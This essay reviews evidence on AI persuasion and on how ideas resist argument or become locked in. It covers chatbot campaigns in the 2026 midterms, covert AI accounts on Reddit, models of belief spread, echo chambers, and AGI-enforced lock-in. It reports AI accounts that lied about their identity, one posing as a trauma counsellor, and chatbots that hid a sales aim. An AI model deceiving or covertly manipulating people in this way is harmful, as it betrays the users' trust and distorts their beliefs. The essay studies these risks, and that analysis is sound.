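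Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. But AI-generated advertisements are usually just ordinary advertisements that were cheaper to make, and many other things can move an election by four points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns reach real audiences, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But the report could include only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones might be harder to catch.

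Tadepalli favours attention as the explanation. Participants in a study have already agreed to a long conversation, whereas a canvasser has to stop someone from shutting the door. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the hard part.

Campaign costs support this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, starts from the principle that people must both receive a message and accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, the paper estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's side of a conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 goes on finding people who will listen.

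AI has done better among people who invite counterarguments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users did. In OpenAI's own tests, where contractors rated written arguments, a similar model had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, so honest argument may explain only part of their success. Users and moderators objected, as *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes, and Reddit then banned the accounts.

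Shoppers who consult a chatbot are also already paying attention to it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose the sponsored product about 61% of the time when a chatbot was free to promote it. When they were told in advance that it would promote certain products, and those products were labelled, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had to hide that it was selling, the figure fell to 40.7%. Hiding the aim made persuasion weaker, as it may have done in Kalla's experiment, while disclosing it gave shoppers little protection. Being free not to talk to the chatbot at all seems to protect them more.

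### Whether later systems could get more attention

Linch estimates that current AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. The estimate covers a broad set of skills, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, and a system that wins every policy argument could still be poor at these.

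More persuasive arguments alone would do little to change this. If only 1.7% of people reply to a chatbot, it can convert at most 1.7% of them. Larger models also seem to bring modest gains, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion* estimates that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. A later system would need to get more people to listen.

A chatbot might not have to work hard to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These users come with questions, so a chatbot's owner doesn't have to interrupt them as a campaign does. In the last days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts about Senate candidates and how to vote (*What does ChatGPT say about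 the election?*, 2026). They ran each question with the chatbot's memory on and off, because ChatGPT can use what someone has told it earlier. Someone who has asked for voting advice gives the answer a kind of attention that they wouldn't give a text message.

Kalla's result suggests that such access may not be enough, because the covert chatbot had it for eight weeks. But the average presumably includes people who never discussed the policy, so we can't tell from it how far a chatbot would move those who sought its opinion, or what would happen if people relied on one adviser for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need study. The effect of one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of many if each adds to the last, and it may overestimate the effect of later ones if people get used to the arguments and stop responding.

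AI can also influence what people pay attention to without talking to them. Tadepalli leaves aside the systems that control what a platform recommends, which could show a claim to people who never agreed to hear it. Platforms already tune recommendations for engagement, and they could be tuned to make people believe a claim instead. This would avoid the problem that made the campaign chatbots fail, but only someone who controls the platform could do it.

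*Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, similarly argued that fears about persuasion on social media at the time were probably overblown, but that powerful persuasion was still worth studying because of how the world might change over the next decade or two. Linch adds that published experiments lag behind the newest models and may not bring out the models' full abilities, as the difference between OpenAI's tests and the Reddit results suggests.

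It is therefore unsafe to treat the 2026 midterms as an upper limit. But there is little reason to expect a sudden jump, because attention is limited and rivals compete for it. If every campaign used a better system to get people's attention, most of the gains would cancel out. They might not if a system's owner had privileged access to people and denied it to rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this concern, noting that developers can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

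### Reach and retention together

In the two-idea model, believers spread an idea to each other. A chatbot campaign wins people over directly. Suppose it wins over a fraction a of the people who don't hold its idea each month, and a fraction m of the holders drop it. If the holders never persuade anyone themselves, the share x who hold the idea settles where gains equal losses:

a(1 − x) = m·x, so x = a/(a + m)

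As rough estimates from the evidence, suppose 1.7% of people talk to the chatbot each month, it changes the minds of 21% of them, and 40% of those changes last through the first month. Multiplying these gives a = 0.0014. After the first month, about 10% of those who still hold the idea drop it each month.

| People who talk to the chatbot each month | Holders lost each month | Share who end up holding the idea |
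|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1.7% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 17% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 46% |
| 1.7% | 0.1% | 59% |

Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the final share in the top row to 2.8%, as would halving the loss rate. But a chatbot that already changes 21% of minds can become at most five times as persuasive, whereas its reach could grow almost sixtyfold, and there is no fixed limit on the factor by which the loss rate could fall. In the last row, an idea with very little reach can still win over most people if almost nobody drops it, although it would take about 24 years to get halfway there.

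The calculation also shows how much the idea's spread depends on the campaign continuing. If holders persuade no one else, a 10% monthly loss halves their number about seven months after the chatbot stops promoting the idea. For that number to keep growing without the campaign while most people don't yet hold the idea, each holder would have to persuade more than one other person every ten months.

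That number is possible. People who care about a subject may persuade a friend about it more often than that, but someone whose opinion on a policy moved a few points after a chat may never mention it again. The chatbot experiments did not follow participants' conversations with other people, and the Twitter data record what people shared but not what they or their followers believed. To find out whether participants persuaded others, researchers would have to survey their friends and relatives, who never spoke to the chatbot.

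## How an idea can make its holders hard to persuade

Most people can eventually come to believe an idea that hardly anyone drops, even if only a few of them hear about it in any one month. People keep many ideas because they are true, useful or pleasant. They keep others partly because those ideas are self-protecting, meaning that their content or practices make people less open to arguments against them. For example, a man who believes that doctors are poisoning their patients has a reason to ignore any doctor who tells him he is wrong.

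### Explaining away the evidence

*Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), which draws on work with the philosopher Johan Braeckman, argues that strange beliefs are less fragile than outsiders often assume, and that they don't last only because believers ignore the evidence or reason badly. Creationists, for example, go to great trouble to explain how Noah fitted all the animals into the ark and whom Cain could have married, which they wouldn't do if they simply ignored problems. Psychologists have found that people like to think of themselves as fair, so they believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found more faults in the study that contradicted their view.

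A belief is easier to keep if it comes with justifications. Jehovah's Witnesses expected Christ to return in 1873–74 and later concluded that he had come as an invisible spirit. A water diviner told the magician James Randi that he excluded his failures from his success rate because his powers weren't working at those times. Some homeopaths hold that every patient is unique, which would make clinical trials pointless, since a trial compares groups of patients.

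Conspiracy theorists can go further and count contrary evidence as confirmation. If the plotters are powerful enough to forge documents, one would expect to find documents that seem to disprove the plot. The historian David Jacobs, who believes that aliens abduct people, explains the thin evidence by saying that the aliens cloud their victims' memories.

Believers can also treat doubt as a fault. Joseph Deleuze tried to heal people with an invisible "magnetic fluid". He and other practitioners thought a sceptic's presence weakened the fluid, so he told them never to work in front of inquisitive people. Some parapsychologists have made a similar claim about psychic powers. On this view, someone who asks for a proper test is to blame when the test fails.

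Boudry thinks these clever-looking defences can arise without anyone planning them. After a prophecy fails, members of a group try out explanations and adopt the one they find most satisfying. The group then carries on with a version of the belief that is harder to refute, while groups that find no good explanation tend to disappear. Hofhuis and Boudry see a similar kind of selection in the witch hunts. Both accounts start from beliefs that survived, which is a weakness because groups that broke up may have had equally good excuses.

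### Discrediting critics in advance

Sigmund Freud argued that people who rejected psychoanalysis were repressing the wishes it described. An analyst who accepted this could treat their objections as symptoms instead of answering them.

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses this kind of advance discrediting to distinguish echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other views, perhaps because all their friends happen to agree, while people in an echo chamber may hear other views all the time but have learned to distrust those who hold them. Showing people what they have missed can free them from a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or make matters worse.

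Nguyen relies mainly on a 2008 study of American conservative media by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. The radio host Rush Limbaugh regularly attacked the mainstream press and gave listeners reasons to distrust anyone who disagreed with him. The listeners' beliefs survived frequent contact with opposing views. Other researchers have found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites for similar lengths of time. Nguyen points out that this finding is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

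The philosopher Endre Begby has described how hearing the other side can strengthen a belief. Suppose a member of a group is 80% sure of its central claim (odds of 4 to 1), and an outsider denies the claim. If the member thinks outsiders are four times as likely to deny the claim when it is false, the odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the group's leader has taught that outsiders will deny the claim whether or not it is true, the denial is no evidence and the member stays at 80%. If the leader has taught that outsiders have something to hide, and so are more likely to deny the claim when it is true (say 90% of the time) than when it is false (60%), the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The leader also gains credibility for having predicted the denial.

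None of these members has reasoned badly. They differ only in what they believe about outsiders, which is why Nguyen describes people in echo chambers as surprisingly close to rational.

Pizzagate is an example of this process. Members of an online forum falsely believed that leading Democrats were involved in a child-trafficking ring at a pizza restaurant. One of them, Edgar Welch, went there with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members decided that Welch was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

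Nguyen tells this story to show how well the forum's beliefs withstood evidence, but Welch seems to have accepted what he saw. He had looked for himself, while the others heard about the empty restaurant from sources they distrusted. Distrust of other people does little to protect a belief from evidence the believer gathers first-hand. It best protects beliefs that people can't check themselves, including most beliefs about secret plots, distant wars and the long-term effects of medicines.

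### Belonging, isolation and borrowed judgement

In an echo chamber as Nguyen defines it, people have to accept certain core beliefs to count as members. This gives them a reason, unrelated to evidence, to keep those beliefs. If a mother's closest friends all come from a group that opposes vaccines, she could lose those friends by changing her mind. If she has doubts, she may not mention them. Jansson calls it "sender filtering" when people keep quiet about things that don't fit the image they want to present. If several members do this, each will hear fewer doubts than the others actually have, and may feel alone in doubting.

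Limiting contact with outsiders is a cruder defence. Traditional accounts of cults describe leaders who cut members off emotionally from everyone else, so that members depend on the group for company as well as information. A religious community that discourages friendships with non-believers does this more mildly. Its members hear fewer arguments against their faith and meet fewer people who live contentedly without it.

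People can also leave the checking to someone who already shares the belief. Everyone has to rely on others for most of what they know. Few patients can judge an antibiotic for themselves, so they trust doctors, who trust medical journals and licensing boards. This becomes a problem when people choose advisers because they agree with them. Nguyen gives the example of someone who trusts a circle of people because they share a belief in the Paleo diet. When they all recommend the diet, it feels like several independent opinions, but choosing them for that belief guaranteed that they would agree.

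### Resistance can protect true beliefs

Someone who opposed the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been wise to believe that most people around them were untrustworthy and trying to undermine their views. Nguyen uses this case to show that almost the same set of beliefs can protect a truth in one place and a falsehood in another. *From belief polarization to echo chambers* similarly argues that building an echo chamber may be a person's best defence when organised deception is widespread in their society.

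Psychologists use a related method, called inoculation, against misinformation. They warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weakened example of the misleading argument and explain what is wrong with it. When people later meet the full argument, they recognise it and find it less convincing. A cult leader who tells followers what critics will say does much the same. The term "epistemic immunity", from *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation*, covers both cases because it describes how firmly someone resists questioning certain ideas or believing certain sources, whether or not they are right to.

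In the example, the member who was 80% sure is right to ignore the outsider if outsiders really would deny the claim whatever the facts. So whether a warning helps or harms depends on its accuracy, which the person receiving it often can't judge. Its subject also matters. People who learn that a speaker can mislead them with carefully selected facts can apply the lesson to anyone, including their own side, but people who learn only that journalists lie will probably be no better at spotting a false claim from a friend.

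### Beliefs that filter other beliefs

A belief can also affect how people judge later ideas on very different subjects. Jansson describes two ways this happens. When people know something about a subject, they compare a new claim with what they already believe. When they don't, they judge the source, often by whether that person seems to share their values and assumptions. Each claim they accept then affects how they judge the next one.

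The order in which people encounter ideas therefore matters. Suppose one student first becomes convinced that scientists are mostly honest, and another that powerful interests hide the truth. Both later hear that a vaccine is safe and that a drug company concealed its side effects. The first student is likely to believe the vaccine is safe and doubt that the company concealed anything, while the second is likely to do the opposite. Each then has more reason to trust the sources they already trusted, so hearing the same news can make them disagree more.

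If people judge claims mainly by who makes them, even unrelated beliefs can become linked. In models by Jansson and Hattiangadi, this filtering was enough to sort people into groups with different packages of beliefs, even though the beliefs in each package were unrelated in content. A new idea could then join an existing package. Once people see it as typical of their own side, their existing distrust of the other side will protect it too.

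Some beliefs change how people judge other ideas. People who learn to value logical consistency will be quicker to notice contradictions in anything they hear, while those who accept that God works in mysterious ways have less reason to worry about a contradiction, at least in religious matters. Jansson, following Acerbi and colleagues, uses the term "regulatory traits" for socially learned traits, such as literacy, openness and persuasiveness, that affect what people learn or pass on later.

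### Why stubbornness can spread

If people learn from others how open to be, openness can become more or less common over time. Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru (2006), in *Cultural evolution developing its own rules*, studied this with a mathematical model in which people may copy each other's traits. They found that cultural evolution favours people who influence others and are hard to influence themselves. Populations in the model quickly became conservative, meaning their members were reluctant to change, even without a genetic preference for conservatism.

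Suppose an open person who meets a stubborn one has a 50% chance of adopting their outlook, including their stubbornness, and the stubborn person has a 10% chance of becoming open. In 100 such meetings, about 50 open people become stubborn and 10 stubborn people become open. Stubbornness spreads, although nobody benefits from it, because stubborn people are more likely to pass on their outlook than to change it.

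The standard theory of cultural evolution suggests a limit to this, since people may copy open-minded people instead if they can see that open-minded people do better. This check is weak for political opinions, because mistaken ones rarely harm their holders. Some reluctance to change may even be helpful. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* argues that people's habit of sticking with past behaviour can make selection among ideas work better.

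The same reasoning applies to two rival ideas when their holders argue directly. In the earlier two-idea model, people had to give up one idea before they could take up the other. Suppose instead that everyone holds either A or B. Let p be the yearly rate at which someone who holds A would convert if everyone around them held B, and let q be the rate for someone who holds B and is surrounded by A. People meet the other side in proportion to its share of the population, so

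change in B's share per year = (p − q) × A's share × B's share

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.04, the ratio of B's share to A's grows at a rate of 0.06 a year. For B to go from 1% of the population to 50%, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/0.06, or about 77 years. The table shows what happens when the rates change.

| Change | p | q | Years for B to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
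| None | 0.10 | 0.04 | 77 |
| B's holders never convert | 0.10 | 0 | 46 |
| B becomes more persuasive | 0.14 | 0.04 | 46 |
| B is only as persuasive as A was, but its holders never convert | 0.04 | 0 | 115 |
| The two sides meet half as often | 0.05 | 0.02 | 153 |
| B's holders never convert, but isolation halves recruitment | 0.05 | 0 | 92 |

Lowering q by 0.04, which makes B's holders harder to persuade, helps B exactly as much as raising p by 0.04, which makes B more persuasive. If both ideas persuade equally well, neither gains on the other, but B takes over once its holders stop listening. This benefit is limited because q can't fall below zero, so an idea that already loses few holders gains more by becoming more persuasive than by making its holders more resistant.

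The last two rows show why it matters how an idea keeps its believers. Distrust of outsiders can lower q while leaving believers free to recruit. Isolation reduces contact in both directions, so it lowers p as well as q. Even if isolation stops every departure, B spreads more slowly than it did with no defence unless p stays above 0.06, which is 60% of its original value.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that children born during the 77 years take up A and B in the same proportions as adults. It also keeps p and q fixed, although holders of A might become more resistant themselves as their share shrank. If that lowered p from 0.10 to 0.04 while q stayed at 0.04, B would stop growing.

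### What weakens these defences

Real defences rarely bring q down to zero. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues joined a small group that expected the world to end, and watched what happened when it didn't. Members who had left their jobs, given away their belongings and gathered to await rescue became more committed and tried harder to win converts. Those who had kept their belongings and waited at home were more likely to give up the belief. Boudry explains this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel uncomfortable when they learn something that makes them look foolish, and more so when they have staked more on the belief.

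Both groups heard the same prophecy and saw it fail, so the idea's content alone can't explain their different reactions. The people who gathered may already have been more convinced, so it's hard to say how much their sacrifices contributed. Still, the case suggests that people give up an idea most easily when they have only just accepted it or have done little about it. A chatbot conversation that shifts someone's support for a policy by a few points creates this kind of shallow commitment.

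Defences can also make recruitment harder. Boudry notes that cults that relied on crude brainwashing generally attracted few people. A belief with too many elaborate excuses also becomes hard to remember and explain. For example, a newcomer can quickly understand a prediction that the world will end in June, but may lose patience with an explanation of why the last four predicted dates were wrong.

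Committed believers can also change their minds when someone answers their own reasons for believing. The AI did this in the conversations about conspiracy theories, and in the experiment with Republicans who believed in fraud in the 2020 election, the firmest believers changed their views the most. If distrust of outsiders blocked every argument, they should have changed the least. This goes against Nguyen's suggestion that outside information has no effect on people in an echo chamber, though Nguyen was writing about mere exposure, not conversations that address a person's particular evidence. The participants had also agreed to talk, which the most isolated believers might refuse.

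An argument can also pass someone's filter by starting from values they already hold. Jansson describes research showing that American moral opinion has become more liberal over several decades, among both liberals and conservatives, on issues such as gay marriage and corporal punishment. Arguments about care and fairness moved both groups, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity moved only conservatives. Opinion changed most on issues where arguments about care and fairness clearly favoured one side. The filters still allowed opinion to change, but they favoured positions whose supporters could appeal to values both groups shared.

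When a well-defended set of beliefs gives way, it may do so suddenly. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding circles upon circles to make their system fit the observations. Each addition solved a problem, but the system grew more complicated and less convincing than its rival. Jansson argues that beliefs are hard to change when they are connected to many others, and that changing one can bring down those that depend on it. Someone who stops trusting a group's leader has to reconsider everything they believed on that leader's word. Nguyen thinks that leaving an echo chamber may require people to rebuild their beliefs almost from scratch.

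### How AI could change resistance

Tuning a message for retention is slow because the results take months to arrive, but tuning it to resist argument may be easier. A program could persuade someone, have a second chatbot argue the other side immediately, and keep the messages whose effect survived. It could also run this test thousands of times on simulated people. In the study of AI promotion of conspiracy theories, researchers already had a second AI rebut the first one's false claims, although they did so to correct the damage. A message that survives one rebuttal may not last for years, but selecting for survival might well produce the defences described here even if nobody asked for them.

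AI could also supply excuses for false beliefs. Boudry argues that intelligent people can be especially hard to talk out of a false belief because they are good at defending it. A believer with a chatbot no longer needs that skill. Someone troubled by a failed prediction can ask for an explanation and get several in seconds, each fitted to the detail that bothers them. The chatbot could instead give the real reason the prediction failed, so its effect depends largely on whether it tends to agree with its users.

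A campaign could use AI to predict which objections each person is likely to meet and warn them beforehand, as a cult leader does for a whole group. For now, chatbots have some advantage in arguing against such a campaign, because many groups that distrust journalists and scientists have not yet decided what to think of chatbots. That advantage could disappear, since ChatGPT was already less able to persuade people who saw it as politically biased. A movement that taught its members to see every chatbot as a tool of its enemies would be protected from their arguments.

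In a group that treats doubt as a fault, a member can ask a chatbot questions without anyone else finding out. But the group could spot those doubts and respond before the member has told anyone if it runs the chatbot itself. A chatbot's companionship might also make leaving a group less lonely, or the chatbot might become a friend that the member would lose by changing their mind, as seems to have happened to some users of the Spiral Personas.

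AI may have a larger effect on contact with opposing views. Recommendation systems often show people what similar users liked. Jansson compares this to judging a claim by its source, except that an algorithm now decides whom each person should trust. Jansson thinks AI could split people into many small groups with little in common, because it can produce and select material for very small audiences. Such a group could limit its members' contact with opposing views without asking them to give up outside friends or jobs. This would hinder recruitment much less than isolation does, since members would still meet outsiders every day and could try to convert them.

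The greatest change may come from people relying on AI to check claims. Chatbots and recommendation systems are much harder to monitor than a calculator, which follows rules that anyone can inspect and whose mistakes would soon become known. If believers and their critics use the same popular chatbot, both sides could come to trust it, and an idea that depends on discrediting outsiders would lose some of its protection. But if each movement has its own chatbot, trained on its own writings, a member who checks a doubtful claim will get a fluent and patient answer from a source already biased toward the belief.

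## Whether persuasion-resistant ideas could become permanent

A movement might lose very few members to argument if they take their doubts to its own chatbot. Its idea could then dominate for a long time, but not necessarily forever, because people leave ideas for many reasons besides argument. They lose interest, marry someone who doesn't share the idea, fall out with other members, or die without teaching it to anyone. A new rival may also displace an idea that has beaten all the existing ones.

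### Dominance without permanence

In the model of direct conversion, everyone holds either A or B, and B gains ground if A's holders convert more readily (at rate p) than B's holders do (at rate q). Call the difference s. Suppose a fraction e of B's holders also go back to A each year for reasons that have nothing to do with meeting A's holders. If x is B's share of the population, then

change in x per year = s·x·(1 − x) − e·x

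The share stops changing when s(1 − x) equals e, which happens at

x = 1 − e/s

In the earlier example p was 0.10 and q was 0.04, so s is 0.06. If 1% of B's holders drift away each year (e = 0.01), B settles at 83% and stays there as long as s and e don't change. If s falls below e, B dies out.

B can die out without getting any worse. Suppose A's supporters find better arguments and q rises to 0.095, which cuts s to 0.005. B then takes about 62 years to fall from 83% of the population to 50%, and another 260 years to fall to 10%. For decades, most people would still hold B, and an observer would have little reason to think it was dying out.

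Complete resistance to argument doesn't prevent this. It makes q zero, so s equals p, but it doesn't change e. If B's holders never convert and p is only 0.005, B still loses more people to boredom and family quarrels than it recruits, and it disappears at the same slow pace.

Many ideas pass mainly from parents to children. The next table shows what share of the original number of believers remains if nobody joins from outside and parents have just enough children to replace themselves.

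| Children who keep the idea | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 4% | almost none |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A religion that keeps 95% of its children in each generation would seem extremely stable to anyone living in it, yet over twenty generations, or roughly 500 years, it would lose almost two thirds of its members. For an idea to be permanent, either people must stop leaving it and new rivals must stop appearing, or recruits and births must make up for its losses forever.

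### How strong beliefs have ended

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have had enough children to make up for the members they lose. According to the Young Center's *Population Growth*, at least 85% of Amish young people typically join the church, and families have about five children. The Amish had 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* reports that their population rose from 177,910 in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025. They persuade almost no outsiders to join. Researchers at Penn State found only 154 who had done so over the past 70 or 80 years.

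If Amish couples have five children and 85% of those children stay Amish, each generation is about 2.1 times as large as the last. With two children per couple and the same retention, the Amish would lose more than half their members in five generations. They need about 2.4 children per couple to break even, so their growth depends on large families as well as on keeping members. This growth can't continue forever. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would outnumber the present US population in just under 200 years, and they would presumably run short of farmland long before that.

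The Muggletonians were a Protestant sect that began in London in 1651, when two tailors announced that they were the last prophets foretold in the Book of Revelation. Members believed that Heaven was six miles above the Earth. They avoided preaching, and for two centuries they cursed people who mocked their faith. About 40 people attended a celebration in 1869, only a quarter of them reportedly born into the faith, so the sect needed adults to join. Two wealthy brothers had paid to publish its books earlier in the century, but few people bought them. A firebomb destroyed the sect's London reading room in 1940, and the last known member, a fruit farmer in Kent, died in 1979. The sect seems to have ended because too few people joined, as nothing suggests that critics talked the last members out of their faith.

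The sect's beliefs had also changed. Members stopped cursing critics in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1913, a visitor summed up the faith in six principles but left out one that Muggleton, the founder the sect was named after, had considered just as important, that God takes no notice of everyday events on Earth. The omission may have been the visitor's own. But reinterpretation can end an idea in this way without ending the group, because later members can keep the name and the books while caring about different parts of those books.

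Force has ended other beliefs. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that the Catholic Church considered heretical. A crusade against them between 1209 and 1229 killed about 200,000 people, but Catharism survived for roughly another 120 years and had vanished from Europe by 1350.

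Enforcement often ends with the person responsible for it. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth I then outlawed the Mass. Support that passes from one ruler to the next can last much longer. According to *short summary of what we owe the future*, a forum post about a book by MacAskill, Confucianism was relatively obscure before it rose under China's Han dynasty, and then stayed influential for over a thousand years.

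Failed predictions ended the Xhosa cattle-killing much faster, in thirteen months. Beliefs about Heaven or the distant past lead to few predictions that could fail so visibly, which probably helps them last.

### How AI could close the exits

MacAskill doesn't think we can infer much about the future from this record of change, because unpredictable change can still end, as it does when a roulette ball settles in one slot. In the past, people who wanted to determine the future died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, could remove all of these limits.

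Much of this case comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable before then and only a few outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society can still change a great deal within that narrow range.

Their main example is a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then gives that AGI control over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. Because the AGI might gradually change its goals as it learns, the government regularly reloads the original version to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts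 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant. These checks would make reinterpretation, which changed the Muggletonians' faith, much harder.

Other technologies would remove other ways that entrenched ideas get replaced. A ruler who existed as software would not age and could fill every important office with copies of itself. People may also become able to choose the beliefs of the AI systems they create, and eventually those of their own children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that could choose its successors' beliefs might stop it. A dictator in such a world would not need to spy on anyone, because the population would sincerely support the regime.

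Someone might even use such technology on themselves. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, whatever the evidence. Of these possibilities, this is the closest to a self-protecting idea becoming permanent through its own content, since the belief would be the believer's reason for making it unchangeable.

MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a gradual process in which a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether this leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10%, the government has roughly even odds of surviving the first seven periods, a total of 1,270 years, but it will eventually lose power. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about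 an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk falls more slowly, from 10% to 5% to 3.3% to 2.5% and so on, the government is again certain to lose power eventually, although it would probably outlast the Sun.

MacAskill is not confident that any of these technologies will arrive, but thinks they are likely enough that uncertainty about how good the future will be should fall by about a third this century. That figure is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

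Ideas could also become permanent without AGI. Before ChatGPT, some people who study AI risk already worried that movements would use persuasive AI to strengthen the beliefs of their own members and children. Parents who feared that a rival's AI would manipulate their children would have a reason to let them use only approved systems. If this meant that 99% of children in each generation kept an idea, rather than 85%, the share of believers left after twenty generations would be 82% rather than 4%. AI could also make censorship far cheaper, since one person with good software might do the work of hundreds of censors.

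Movements with much better tools than their rivals might also absorb those rivals. But even 99% retention would not make a movement permanent, and this route to permanence depends on keeping members isolated, which is difficult when a teenager with an ordinary phone could ask a different chatbot.

### A loop between chatbots and their users

False beliefs might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and companies train later chatbots on what those people write next. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

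In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes a new, imprecise measurement at every step, and also hears from an AI that has combined everyone's current estimates. The person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier opinion. So they count that opinion twice, the AI learns from the result, and the error goes round again. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to miss the truth if

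number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in AI > 1

Trust of 1 means taking another person's estimate at its stated reliability, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value.

The threshold exists because each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by this product. If the product is 0.9, fifty trips reduce that weight to about half a percent of its original value. If it is 1.1, fifty trips multiply the weight by 117. Each new measurement still carries the same weight as before, so the old opinion soon outweighs new measurements by too much for them to correct it, and the group grows more and more certain of an estimate it formed early on.

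The proof doesn't show how far from the truth that estimate will be. In this model a "false" belief is any estimate that isn't exactly right, and a group that pooled many good measurements early on might be only slightly wrong. People in the model also never realise that the AI is repeating their own views back to them. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach. They say fact-checking and AI knowledge from non-human sources could also counteract the loop.

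In a simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played a trusted expert that got its views by summarising everyone else's. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, opinions started with an average close to the midpoint and ended around 90% of the way to one side after 200 rounds.

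The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't show whether evidence would have changed their minds. A single model also simulated every person, and its biases may explain why opinions moved to an extreme instead of settling in the middle.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 exchanges between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

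They then checked whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since companies train newer versions on more recent human text. The trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. But when they followed the most active individual users and allowed for other differences, the drop on their main measure could have been due to chance. All six of their measures showed a drop, but only two of the drops were statistically significant.

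This is weak evidence of lock-in. The study measured what people typed into a chatbot, which may reflect their tasks more than their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest testing whether the chatbot causes the drops by using a browser extension to alter its answers for randomly chosen users.

If the loop is real, it will be hard to remove. Developers can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that this doesn't help if chatbots have already influenced the people who wrote the rest. Language models that talk only to each other also converge, as the AI-only story chains did. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that their output can converge in meaning even while its wording stays varied. The paper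 treats the long-term behaviour of mixed groups of people and models as an open question.

### When the world changes and the belief doesn't

A fixed belief can become costly as circumstances change, which gives people a reason to drop it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how a personal AI assistant might delay this. In their model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions:

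change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

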